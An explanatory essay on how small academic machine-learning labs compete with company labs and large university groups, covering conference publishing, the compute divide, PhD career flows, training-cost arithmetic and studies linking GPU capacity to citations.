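# How small academic machine-learning labs compete with large research groups, and what the competition does to published research

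## Background: how machine-learning research is published and who competes

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Universities still produce most of the papers on it, and many of those papers come from small labs with one professor and a few students. These labs can typically use a handful of GPUs (the processors on which most machine-learning models train and run) for days at a time. They work on the same questions as far larger groups and send their papers to the same places. Some of the larger groups are company laboratories with thousands of GPUs, and others are university groups whose main advantage is their number of people.

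Credit in machine learning goes mostly to whoever publishes a result first, and careers depend on publishing at a few selective conferences. A small lab therefore has reason to find out who else is working on a problem, and what experiments they can afford to run, before it commits a student to the problem for six months.

### From experiment to credited paper

A typical paper begins with an idea for a new method or a question about an old one, which researchers then test with experiments. The experiments usually compare the method with earlier ones on a benchmark, a fixed test used to score every method. The student who did most of the work is normally listed as the first author, and the professor who secured the funding and directed the project is listed last.

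Many authors post a paper as a preprint as soon as they finish it, most often on arXiv, an open archive whose moderators check that a submission belongs there but do not referee it. The preprint goes online within days, and researchers point to its date if they later argue over priority (the credit for publishing a result first).

The paper then goes to a conference. The best-known general conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, while ACL is the best known for language and CVPR for computer vision. Each has a fixed submission deadline. NeurIPS, for instance, usually takes papers in May, announces decisions in September and meets in December.

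The programme chairs, who run the selection, assign each paper to three or more reviewers and to an area chair, an established researcher who oversees a batch of submissions. Each reviewer reads the paper, scores it and writes a report. The authors do not learn who the reviewers are, and the reviewers should not know who the authors are, though they can easily find out if a preprint with names on it is online. After some weeks the authors see the reports and write a reply, often with extra experiments that a reviewer asked for. They have about a week, so a group with idle GPUs can run a missing comparison, while a group without them has to argue that it is unnecessary. The reviewers discuss the reply, the area chair makes a recommendation and the programme chairs decide. The conference publishes accepted papers in its proceedings. Authors usually revise a rejected paper and submit it to the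 next conference. Each round takes around four months, so a paper rejected twice may be published a year after its preprint.

Most reviewers are also authors with submissions of their own, and many are doctoral students. They learn what makes an experiment convincing from the papers they read and write. When the best-known papers come from laboratories with far more hardware, reviewers may expect experiments that small laboratories cannot run.

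### Why conferences count for more than journals

In computer science, a conference paper is full-length, refereed and final, whereas in most sciences a conference talk comes before the journal article. Computer scientists publish this way mainly because it is faster. A journal may take a year or more over several rounds of review, and by then a machine-learning method can be out of date. The top conferences also reject most submissions, so an acceptance gives hiring and grant committees a quick signal of quality when their members have no time to read the work.

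Journal articles outnumber conference papers in AI as a whole, but that is a far wider field than the one where NeurIPS sets the standard. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, charts about 124,000 journal articles on AI in 2024 against 62,000 conference papers, with roughly as many again in repositories such as arXiv. These figures include any computer-science publication that an automatic classifier tags as AI. Recent papers may also be counted under repositories until a conference or journal publishes them.

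*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) uses data on 150,000 computer scientists to compare authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the paper itself than counting successful researchers' publications does. Acceptance raised the probability of moving to a top technology firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. It also made female students and postdocs more likely to get tenure-track posts, the university jobs that can lead to a permanent professorship.

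The evidence on grants is more anecdotal. For *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*, Work (2016) interviewed twelve researchers, one of whom had left academia for a company and felt freer there. This person said the pressure in a university was always to produce the next paper, and then to have enough papers for the next funding form.

### Two kinds of pressure

One advantage larger competitors have over a small lab is computing power, or compute. A training run that occupies 1,000 GPUs for a month uses 30,000 GPU-days. A lab with eight GPUs would need more than ten years to match it, even if the model fit in their memory. The lab cannot run that experiment, but it can study the question at a smaller scale, or study the finished model if its owner releases it. The term "compute divide" refers to this gap between companies and universities, and between rich and poor universities.

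Large groups also put pressure on small labs through head count, which requires no special hardware. Suppose each student tries one idea per season and each idea has a one in ten chance of becoming a publishable result. With *n* students, the chance that at least one idea works is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 27% for three students and 96% for thirty. The larger group can expect three successes a season, and the smaller one about one every three seasons. These figures are only an illustration, and students in one group share a supervisor's tastes, so their ideas tend to fail together more often than the formula assumes. Still, a group that can try thirty ideas at once, each needing few resources, will try many that a small lab might have picked for that reason.

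A lab that switches from expensive topics to inexpensive ones avoids competing with the companies but may then compete with the large student groups.

AI agents have recently become able to do some of the work of a junior researcher. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier (2026) cite OpenAI's figure that, for its median researcher, agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. A company with spare compute can now use some of it to run agents, much as a lab would use extra students.

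### How the leading models moved into companies

Small labs were not always at a disadvantage in hardware. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with AlexNet, a neural network they trained in about a week on two gaming GPUs. The result made deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, the field's dominant approach and the GPU its standard tool. The following year Hinton sold a start-up built out of his lab to Google and moved there with two of his graduate students. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, a summary of a 2026 economics paper, treats that sale as the beginning of a wider shift of AI research from universities to large technology firms.

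In a paper in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured how far the shift to industry had gone by the early 2020s. Eastwood summarised their findings for MIT's business school in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*. Industry's models were on average 29 times larger than academia's, and the largest model in any given year came from industry 96% of the time. The number of papers with an industry co-author had nearly doubled since 2000. Thompson contrasted AI with pharmaceuticals, where universities can find a new drug target at reasonable cost and leave the clinical trials to companies. He argued that work on a large AI model is harder to divide because new functions have to be built on top of the whole existing system.

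By 2025 universities were producing very few notable models on their own. Of the 95 notable models that year, Stanford HAI attributes 87 to industry (91.6%), five to collaborations between industry and academia, two to other bodies and one to academia alone. OpenAI had 19 and Google 12. The list comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that picks models by hand for advances in performance, historical importance or citations, so it doesn't include every model. It also leaves out research that doesn't produce a model, such as a university paper that explains why a training method works or shows that a popular benchmark is faulty.

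Unlike notable models, most AI publications come from academia, which produced 68.1% of those with a known author affiliation in 2024, compared with industry's 11.5%. The number of publications from industry alone among each year's 100 most-cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. This may mean that small labs have less to fear from companies than the model counts suggest. It may also mean that companies have stopped publishing their most important work. Some evidence supports this second explanation, since developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code. Both explanations could be true, and a lab that publishes openly may compete with fewer company papers than it did in 2022 while knowing less about what companies have already tried.

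### Doctoral students and the pull of industry

Doctoral students make up most of the people doing experiments in a university lab. The standard source on them in North America is the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which covers departments that award doctorates in computing. Its totals are somewhat low because on average 73% of US institutions respond, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). For 2024–25, the survey lists 16,989 doctoral students in computer science and 1,909 new doctorates, with AI and machine learning the largest specialty among the new graduates. Including computer engineering and information science, there were about 19,000 doctoral students. Stanford HAI takes a figure of 4,220 tenure-track faculty from the same survey, which gives four or five students per professor. The two totals may not cover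 exactly the same departments, but evidently a professor ordinarily has a few students, and a group of thirty is an exception.

The supply of doctoral researchers in computer science may soon shrink. Among departments that reported every year, new doctoral enrolments fell 15% in 2025, even though applications have risen steeply since 2022.

After graduating, most new AI PhDs go to companies. Stanford HAI's counts for the United States and Canada, which also come from the Taulbee Survey, show how the balance has moved:

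| Year | To industry | To academia | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 49% |
| 2016 | 134 | 63 | 67% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 65% |

Stanford HAI reads the fall in industry's share since 2022 as a challenge to talk of a "brain drain". That seems a little generous, because the share fell as the number staying in academia grew, while the number going to industry did not fall. In newer figures for all computing doctorates awarded in the United States, industry's share fell similarly, from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, but rose again to 61.4% in 2025.

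Professors leave for industry less often than headlines imply. Of the faculty departures that departments reported in the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, only 7.5% were to industry, while 39% were retirements and 38% were moves to other universities. However, these figures cover all of computing, and machine learning is where companies are hiring. They may also miss professors who join a company without giving up their university post. One of Work's interviewees said that many of the big names moving to companies were on leave and still held a professorship somewhere.

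Schneier (2026), in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, mentions a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to a single researcher. That offer is an outlier, but the pay gap between industry and academia is also large for less famous researchers. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) tracked 42,000 AI researchers over two decades for *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* and found that the top 1% of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. Researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that moves to top firms reduce the number of public AI papers by about 1,000 a year. This is a small share of the quarter of a million AI publications that Stanford HAI counts annually, though a count doesn't measure how good the missing papers would have been.

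### What researchers expected in 2016

Work interviewed twelve people in the field between June and August 2016, and the interviews are a useful record of what they thought would happen next. The interviewees came from universities and companies in the United States, Canada and Britain, and were found through one another's recommendations. Work warns that they do not represent the field.

Almost none of them worried about people moving to industry. Half pointed out that there were too few faculty jobs anyway. AI had been through booms before, and most expected companies to lose interest again and many researchers to return to universities. One industry researcher disagreed, comparing AI to chip manufacturing, which had once been an academic field but no longer was.

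Researchers disagreed more about resources. One said that some work with very large data sets and computing infrastructure was possible only in industry. Some company researchers played down this advantage because findings still had to hold up on public data sets. But one academic had already seen the standard of proof change. After DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made its name with programs that learned to play Atari video games, reviewers began to recommend rejecting papers that had no Atari experiments. The academic thought these reviewers had come to expect such results, and did not necessarily work at DeepMind.

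After ten years, new AI PhDs have not shifted back toward universities. About two-thirds went into industry in both 2016 and 2024, and the number of people doing so more than doubled. Model-building has moved from universities to companies, as chip-making did.

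## Working out which topics a small lab can afford

Companies now build nearly all the leading models, but a small lab can publish without building one. It only has to run the experiments for one paper, and it can estimate their cost before a student commits to the topic. For language models, the estimate takes a few lines of arithmetic.

### The cost of a training run

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to get better at predicting the next token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a rule for the cost that researchers still use:

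training cost in FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. For each parameter, the model performs about two operations to process a token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of six. The rule leaves out the operations used to compare tokens with one another, which increase with the length of text the model reads at once. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, these add about 8% for a model that represents each token with 2,048 numbers and reads 2,048 tokens at a time. Researchers also differ over whether to count the parameters that store the vocabulary, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains, but this matters mainly for very small models.

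A lab converts FLOPs into days by dividing by the speed of its hardware. The A100, a data-centre GPU common in universities, has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOPs per second in 16-bit arithmetic, according to NVIDIA's *A100 datasheet*. Real programs run slower because the GPU spends time waiting for data from memory or from other GPUs. Four A100s running at 40% of peak perform about 500 trillion FLOPs per second.

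Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or about 2.8 days on those four GPUs. Training one with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens takes about 136 days. Both examples use 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that DeepMind researchers found in 2022 to give the best model for a fixed amount of training compute. At a constant ratio, the compute required grows with the square of the model's size, so the second model needs 49 times as much as the first.

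A paper needs many runs. Comparing four methods, with five runs of each to average out chance, takes twenty. On the same four GPUs at 40% of peak, the totals are:

| Parameters | Training tokens | One run | Twenty runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 40 minutes | 13 hours |
| 300 million | 6 billion | 6 hours | 5 days |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.8 days | 56 days |
| 3 billion | 60 billion | 25 days | 1.4 years |
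| 7 billion | 140 billion | 136 days | 7.5 years |

A lab with four A100s can just about finish a paper on 1-billion-parameter models in the roughly four months between conference deadlines, provided nobody else needs the GPUs and few runs fail. With 300-million-parameter models, it has time to recover from mistakes. Model size also matters when reviewers ask for more experiments, because the lab can complete only two more runs of the larger model in the week allowed for a reply.

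The 40% is the least certain number in the estimate. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on large clusters of H100s, the generation after the A100. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives only 21% for Beam, a recent language model trained on much newer GPUs, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026) cites cases below 10%. At 20%, every time in the table doubles. A lab can replace the guess with a measurement by training for an hour and counting the tokens processed.

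The same arithmetic applies to models that somebody else has trained. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, also takes 6 FLOPs per parameter per token. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes a little over two hours on the four A100s, and twenty such runs take two days. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and learns from their scores. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that this uses 8 FLOPs per parameter for each generated token, or 10 if the method also compares the model with a fixed reference copy. At the lower figure, generating and learning from 500 million tokens would take the 7-billion-parameter model about 16 hours, and probably longer because generating text tends to use GPUs inefficiently. A lab that could never train such a model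 from scratch can still use one for all of a paper's experiments.

### What academics have, and what it can train

In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked academics what hardware they had and then measured what it could do. They circulated a survey for three weeks in April 2024 by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions replied, about 60% of them doctoral students. They were asked what one person could use for one project, which is more relevant to a student than what the department owns.

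A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, then the newest data-centre GPUs, and 41% could not spread a training run over more than one machine. Waits for a free GPU could reach two or three days and grew longer before deadlines. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their cluster three out of five or lower. One professor at a liberal arts college had a desktop computer with four gaming GPUs instead of a cluster.

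Renting did not fill the gap, since 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. The high price of renting helps explain why. Buying a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000, while reserving the equivalent from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. The 2025 report *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* also calls cloud computing prohibitively expensive for leading-edge research.

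Most respondents used their GPUs to fine-tune models, run finished ones or train small ones. Only 17% had pretrained a model (trained it from scratch on a large body of data), and those models had under a billion parameters. The sample was only 50 volunteers, recruited partly through social media, and people short of GPUs may have been more willing to answer.

For the second half of the study, Khandelwal and colleagues estimated how long academic hardware would need to reproduce nine published models exactly, with the original settings and amount of data. They timed a few training steps on random data and extrapolated to the full run. They did this first with default software settings, then with faster code and up to 22 combinations of techniques that save memory, for example by splitting the model's data between GPUs. These are some of their estimates, in days:

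| Model | Four A100s, default settings | Four A100s, best settings | Eight H100s, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters (language) | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 41 | 18 | 4 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | would not run | 71 | 15 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | would not run | 170 | 32 |
| RoBERTa, 350 million (language) | 174 | 100 | 23 |
| ViT, 325 million (images) | 62 | 14 | 4 |

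Pythia is a family of open language models built for research. Its developers trained the 1-billion-parameter version on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. The same training takes 72 GPU-days on four A100s with the best settings. Among the Pythia models that could run with the default settings, the best settings were 4.3 times faster on average. A student who spends a week tuning the software may therefore speed up training more than the lab would by doubling its hardware.

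However, the best times look optimistic. Pythia's developers trained each model on about 300 billion tokens, so the rule of six gives 42 days for the 1-billion-parameter model on four A100s at 40% of peak, close to the 41 days for default settings. By the paper's own FLOP count, the GPUs would have to run at about 98% of peak to finish in 18 days, and at about 70% to match the times for the two largest Pythia models. Meta's engineers reached around 40% with Llama 3.1. The times also leave out loading real data, saving the model and recovering from crashes, because they come from timing a few steps on random data. A lab should probably plan on 41 days until it has timed a longer run of its own. The paper's evidence that some models need memory-saving techniques to run at all is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the timing.

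The title refers to a choice between money and time. By the same estimates, a lab could reproduce the 1-billion-parameter Pythia in 8 days with four H100s and $130,000 of hardware, or in 108 days with two gaming GPUs and $4,000 of hardware. Few papers need an exact reproduction, though. Pythia was trained on 300 tokens per parameter, fifteen times as many as the models in the first table. A lab comparing two training methods can often stop at 20 billion tokens.

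### What has changed since 2024

The survey is more than two years old, but *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relied on it in November for the number of GPUs academics can use. Nobody seems to know how much better equipped a typical lab is today. In language processing, at least, the share of papers reporting only one or two GPUs fell from 49.5% in 2020 to 35.9% in 2025 (*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, 2026).

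New GPUs are much faster than the A100. NVIDIA's B300, which Beam's developers used, has about seven times the A100's peak speed. They achieved only 21% of that peak, but even at that rate one B300 does nearly the work of four A100s running at 40% of theirs. A lab that replaced its four A100s with four B300s would have nearly four times the compute and, at 20 tokens per parameter, could train models about twice as large in the same number of days.

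What a small lab can buy depends on grants, and these have become more concentrated. Allen and Taufer report from the Taulbee Survey that each of the best-funded tenth of US doctoral computing departments spent at least $28.5 million on research in 2024 and at least $45.5 million in 2025, while spending at the poorer departments barely changed. The National Science Foundation, the main US funder of academic computing research, made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 fiscal year, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%.

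Matching a company's small model has also become far more expensive, because companies now train these models on trillions of tokens. A larger model trained on fewer tokens would perform better for the same training budget, but a small one is cheaper to run afterwards. *ÜberWeb* (2026), by a team at the data-curation company DatologyAI, gives the example of LFM-2.5-1.2B, which has 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on 28 trillion tokens. Reproducing it would take four A100s about twelve years. A lab can train a model of the same size in days on far fewer tokens, but it cannot satisfy a reviewer who expects that model to match the company's on benchmarks.

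Better data reduces the gap somewhat. DatologyAI's 3-billion-parameter model outperformed LFM-2.5-1.2B on tests in many languages with about a tenth of the training compute. The company sells this kind of data selection, so it has an interest in the result. Even with the savings, training the model would take four A100s more than a year. To find out which data helped, the team also trained 39 models with 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens each, covering thirteen languages at three levels of data quality. Companies regard runs like these as small controlled experiments, but all 39 would take the same four A100s more than two and a half years.

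### Whether compute has pushed academics out of topics

If small labs choose topics they can afford, academics should have become scarcer in fields where costs rose. Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, who later co-wrote the *Science* paper on industry's share of AI models, looked for this effect in *The De-democratization of AI* (2020). They collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer-science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences were in AI and 47 were in other areas, such as software engineering and mobile computing.

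They treated AlexNet's win in 2012 as a shock that suddenly made GPUs valuable in AI but not elsewhere in computer science. To estimate what would have happened without it, they used the generalised synthetic control method. This method extracts the trends shared by the non-AI conferences and works out how closely each AI conference followed each trend before 2012. It then projects each AI conference forward as if it had kept following those trends, adjusting for its number of papers. The estimated effect is the difference between the real count and the projected one.

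By this measure, universities ranked in the world's top 50 published 40 more papers per AI conference per year than they would have otherwise, and 46 large technology firms published 44 more. Universities ranked 51 to 200 showed no clear change. Those ranked 201 to 300 together published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 about 6 fewer. Because AI conferences grew enormously in those years, a university could publish more papers than before and still fall short of the projection.

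The pattern held up in several checks. Ahmed and Wahed found no effect on firms when they pretended that the shock had come in 2009 or had hit software engineering. They still found losses at lower-ranked universities when they used rankings from 2011, which AlexNet could not have influenced. When they divided the credit for each paper among its authors, every group of universities below the top 50 lost ground.

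It is harder to show that compute was the cause. After 2012, companies also hired AI researchers at high salaries and built up private data sets, and students crowded into the field. Any of these could have favoured rich universities. Ahmed and Wahed's evidence for compute comes partly from abstracts at one conference, AAAI, where firms and top universities mentioned GPUs more often and lower-ranked universities wrote more about older, less expensive methods. But a university without deep-learning experts would also write about older methods, however many GPUs it had.

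The study also ranks universities rather than labs, so a professor with three students at a top-50 university counts among the winners. Much of the winners' gain came from collaboration between firms and universities. Their joint papers rose by 41 per conference per year, compared with 8 for papers by firms alone, and most of the new partnerships were with top-50 universities. For a small lab, a collaborator at a company may have mattered as much as its own hardware.

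In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) compared the 25 largest topics in machine learning, using about 1.2 million papers from 2012 to 2021. They counted compute-related words in the abstracts. They chose these words from the most common ones in abstracts describing models that took at least 10¹⁹ FLOPs to train, keeping those they linked to large-scale computing. A 10% rise in these words was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of a topic's papers written by academics alone. In language modelling the fall was 2.76%.

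These figures are modest. Over the decade, the words became 17.8% more common in academic abstracts and 33% more common in industry abstracts. At a 1.73% fall in the academic-only share for every 10% increase in the words' frequency, those increases would correspond to a fall of roughly 3 to 6%.

The words are also a rough proxy for compute. Alongside "GPU" and "parallelism", the list includes "size", "days", "memory" and "engineering". An abstract about a method that saves memory counts the same as one about a giant model, as does any abstract that mentions "long short-term memory", a popular type of neural network that can be quite small. Besiroglu and colleagues report that the pattern holds under reasonable changes to the list.

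A second problem would remain even with a different list of words. Use of compute words grew faster in companies' abstracts, so a topic that attracts more company authors will tend to score higher on those words even if no academic has left it. The academic-only share also falls whenever a professor takes on a company co-author, and Ahmed and Wahed's figures suggest that this happened a lot. The correlation therefore fits academics being pushed out of expensive topics, but also companies entering those topics and academics writing papers with them.

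The same paper has more direct evidence of the gap in hardware. In papers at NeurIPS 2021, teams with industry authors reported using hardware five times as powerful as other teams reported. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies working alone produced 16 and universities working alone produced one. Besiroglu and colleagues also describe academics turning to models that companies have trained and released. Their example is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers. That count includes papers by company researchers, so it is better evidence of BERT's popularity than of a shift among academics.

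*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of more than 500 AI researchers in the United States, two-thirds of them academics. Respondents had rejected or abandoned projects for lack of data or people more often than for lack of compute, and 43% had never rejected one for lack of compute. If a project's budget doubled, about half said they would first hire researchers or engineers, and a fifth said they would first buy compute. Academics reported using about as many GPU-hours as people in industry on their most compute-intensive project of the previous five years.

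An hour on a gaming GPU counts the same as an hour on an H100, so similar GPU-hours do not mean similar compute. The survey also came before ChatGPT, which drew much of the field towards large language models. But the main difficulty is that researchers choose projects that suit their resources, as Gelles and colleagues acknowledge. A researcher who never considers training a large model won't reject that project for lack of GPUs. One respondent said they chose projects that a lack of compute would not block, and that there were several lifetimes' worth of them.

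The most believable account of how compute shapes academic research, it seems to me, is that most academics stopped considering expensive projects some time ago and so don't feel blocked. The evidence doesn't show how many would have chosen those projects if they'd had more GPUs. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found no strong correlation between compute and whether the work was academic or industrial. Even in research on foundation models (large models that others adapt to many tasks), then, academic and industrial groups may overlap more in compute than stories of displacement imply.

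### Who checks the large models

If academics leave large models to companies, the public may learn less about what is wrong with those models. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that companies have weak incentives to look for faults, because customers and regulators find the risks hard to judge and a company that stops to test may lose to one that doesn't. Academics have no product to protect, and tenured professors are hard to dismiss. A well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models had authors from universities and Google, and Google reportedly dismissed one of its employees over it.

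Companies also share less of what outsiders need to check their work. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models, about 81% of the all-academic teams released their code. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that about 49% of all-company teams would do so. The sample is small, but a gap that large matters to anyone trying to repeat an experiment.

Academics don't need to train a model to study it. Many companies publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, examine and alter. Running a finished model takes only 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, since nobody has to adjust the parameters. Four A100s at 40% of peak could put 100 million tokens through a 7-billion-parameter model in about 47 minutes. That is enough text for a small lab to test the model for bias, look for ways around its safety training or study how it represents facts. The many papers on BERT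 came from this kind of access, and Meta released its OPT models in 2022 partly so that outsiders could work on bias and toxicity.

I find this reply convincing for questions about what a finished model does, with two reservations. Companies choose which models to release, which partly determines what academics study. The largest open models are also hard for a small lab to run. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters needs 800 gigabytes of memory, while four of the larger A100s have 320 between them, so the lab would have to compress the model or borrow hardware. For models that companies keep private, Besiroglu and colleagues suggest audits by independent organisations and structured access, in which the company lets approved researchers examine a model under agreed conditions.

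Open weights help much less with questions about why a model turned out as it did. To find out whether a model's abilities come from its training method or its data, researchers have to retrain it with one of them changed. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 that learned about images by matching them with captions. Researchers credited its success largely to a training method that contrasts right and wrong captions. In 2023, controlled experiments by researchers at Google showed that the method contributed less than previously thought. Small labs could have downloaded CLIP at any time in those two years, but the experiments required training new models.

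## Whether more compute brings acceptance and citations

A small lab can often study a topic but not pay for the largest experiments on it. For example, its students can compare methods on a model with 300 million parameters, while a large group can repeat the comparison at 7 billion. The smaller experiments might make a paper less likely to be accepted or reduce the citations it later receives. There is much better evidence on citations than on acceptance.

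### How much hardware published papers report

The largest study of the question is *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, by Shuai Chen and three colleagues. It covers 13,921 papers published between 2020 and 2025 in the main programmes of ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, three leading conferences on language processing. The team had to identify the hardware used for each paper from its text.

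The team removed each paper's introduction and discussion of earlier work, where authors often mention other people's hardware. They then had a language model read the rest in short, overlapping pieces and list the type and number of GPUs used in the paper's own experiments. As a check, they annotated 400 papers by hand. The model scored 0.88 out of 1 for getting both type and number right, on a measure that penalises both missed and invented GPUs.

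Chen and colleagues then calculated each paper's GPU capacity:

capacity = number of GPUs × peak speed of one GPU

If a paper describes several set-ups, only the largest counts. Eight A100s have a capacity of 8 × 312 = 2,496 trillion FLOPs per second (TFLOP/s), whether they ran for an hour or three months.

Among papers that gave enough detail, median capacity rose almost fourteenfold, from about 91 TFLOP/s in 2020 to 1,248 in 2025. The 2025 figure equals the peak speed of four A100s, and the typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could also use four GPUs. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more. Hao and colleagues studied 5,889 papers on foundation models accepted at eight conferences between 2022 and 2024, and also found a median of four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few papers used very large clusters. A small lab with four A100s therefore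 has about as much hardware as the median paper reports, though several projects may have to share it.

### Compute and citations

In each year from 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of papers by capacity had 84–90% of all the capacity that Chen and colleagues could measure. The same papers received 27–32% of the citations and 20–33% of the awards. Their share of citations was higher than the roughly 20% expected if capacity and citations were unrelated, but far lower than their share of capacity. Of these papers, 14.5% were in the most-cited tenth for their conference and year, compared with 9.1% of other papers. More than 70% of the papers in that most-cited tenth came from groups with less hardware.

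Papers that use many GPUs also differ from others in other ways. Work on language-model agents, for instance, tends to use far more hardware than work on syntax, and the two topics may attract different numbers of citations regardless of hardware. Chen and colleagues therefore fitted regression models that compare papers from the same conference and year and adjust for topic, number of authors and number of organisations. For citations, they used 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023, which had had time to be cited. The first column of figures gives their estimates. The second is calculated from the first, because every doubling of compute has the same effect in these models.

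| Outcome | Ten times the capacity | Twice the capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Citation percentile within topic and year | +3.5 points | +1.1 points |
| Average number of citations | +61% | +15% |
| Chance of being in the most-cited tenth | +3.8 points | +1.2 points |
| Chance of an award | +0.9 points | +0.3 points |

A paper's citation percentile is roughly the percentage of papers on the same topic and from the same year that have fewer citations. If a paper with four GPUs is at the 50th percentile, a similar paper with forty would be an estimated 3.52 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.27 to 5.77), and one with eight would be about 1 point higher. With percentiles from OpenAlex, an open database that has its own way of sorting papers into fields, the estimated gain from four to forty GPUs was only 1.26 points and could be zero.

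Chen and colleagues also report that adding capacity to the percentile model raised its R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the model explains, by 0.0042, or less than half a percentage point. So a paper's hardware is almost useless for predicting how it will rank within its topic. Hardware can still matter, because citations also depend on the idea, the timing, the authors' fame and a good deal of luck, and any single factor will explain little of the variation.

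The other rows of the table are less reassuring for a small lab. A 61% increase in average citations is large, even for ten times the hardware. The increase falls to 19% when the model gives less weight to the most-cited papers, so a few very successful papers probably account for much of the gain. The extra 3.8 points in the third row are also substantial, since the average chance is about 10%. If hardware causes these differences, having fewer GPUs does little harm to a lab that wants a steady record of respectable papers, but more to one hoping to write one of the year's best-known papers.

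### Other reasons for the citation gap

Groups with more GPUs may also have better-known authors, whose papers attract citations whatever hardware they use. Chen and colleagues tested this on 2,077 papers by controlling for the authors' earlier citations, the team's publishing experience and the visibility of their institutions. The gain in citation percentile associated with more compute fell from 3.1 points to 2.7. Reputation, as far as these variables measure it, therefore explains only a small part of the link between compute and citations.

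The same doubt applies to the older finding that company papers attract more citations. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, analysed 10,772 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR between 2015 and 2019. They sorted the papers by searching author affiliations for company and university names. Papers from companies alone had a higher median citation count than papers from universities alone in each of the five years.

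Hagendorff and Meding did not measure hardware, and they point out that companies may simply hire academics whose work already does well. Timing could also matter. Company papers took up two growing topics, adversarial methods and reinforcement learning, about two years before university papers did, and early papers on a growing topic have more later papers to cite them. The two groups were also not fully separate, since 15–20% of the purely academic papers mentioned a company in their acknowledgements. Company compute may have contributed to the lead, but this comparison can't separate its effect from the other factors.

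Hao and colleagues found that institutions with more computing power had more citations per paper. The link was modest when they counted GPUs and stronger when they measured the GPUs' combined speed. They acknowledge that reputation and researchers' networks probably influence the result. Chen and colleagues compared individual papers rather than institutions and adjusted for some of these differences, so their estimate better indicates how extra hardware might affect a particular paper.

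### What a sample of accepted papers leaves out

All the papers in Chen and colleagues' main analysis had already passed review, so selection bias could hide much of the advantage of compute.

Looking only at accepted papers can hide how much large experiments matter. Suppose reviewers give a paper up to ten points for its idea and up to five for its experiments, and accept papers that score at least ten. A large group whose experiments earn all five points needs an idea worth five, while a small lab whose experiments earn two needs an idea worth eight. Accepted papers from small labs will then have better ideas on average and may receive just as many citations, even though the small lab lost every paper with an idea worth at least five but less than eight points. A sample of accepted papers also leaves out projects that students gave up, or never considered, for lack of GPUs.

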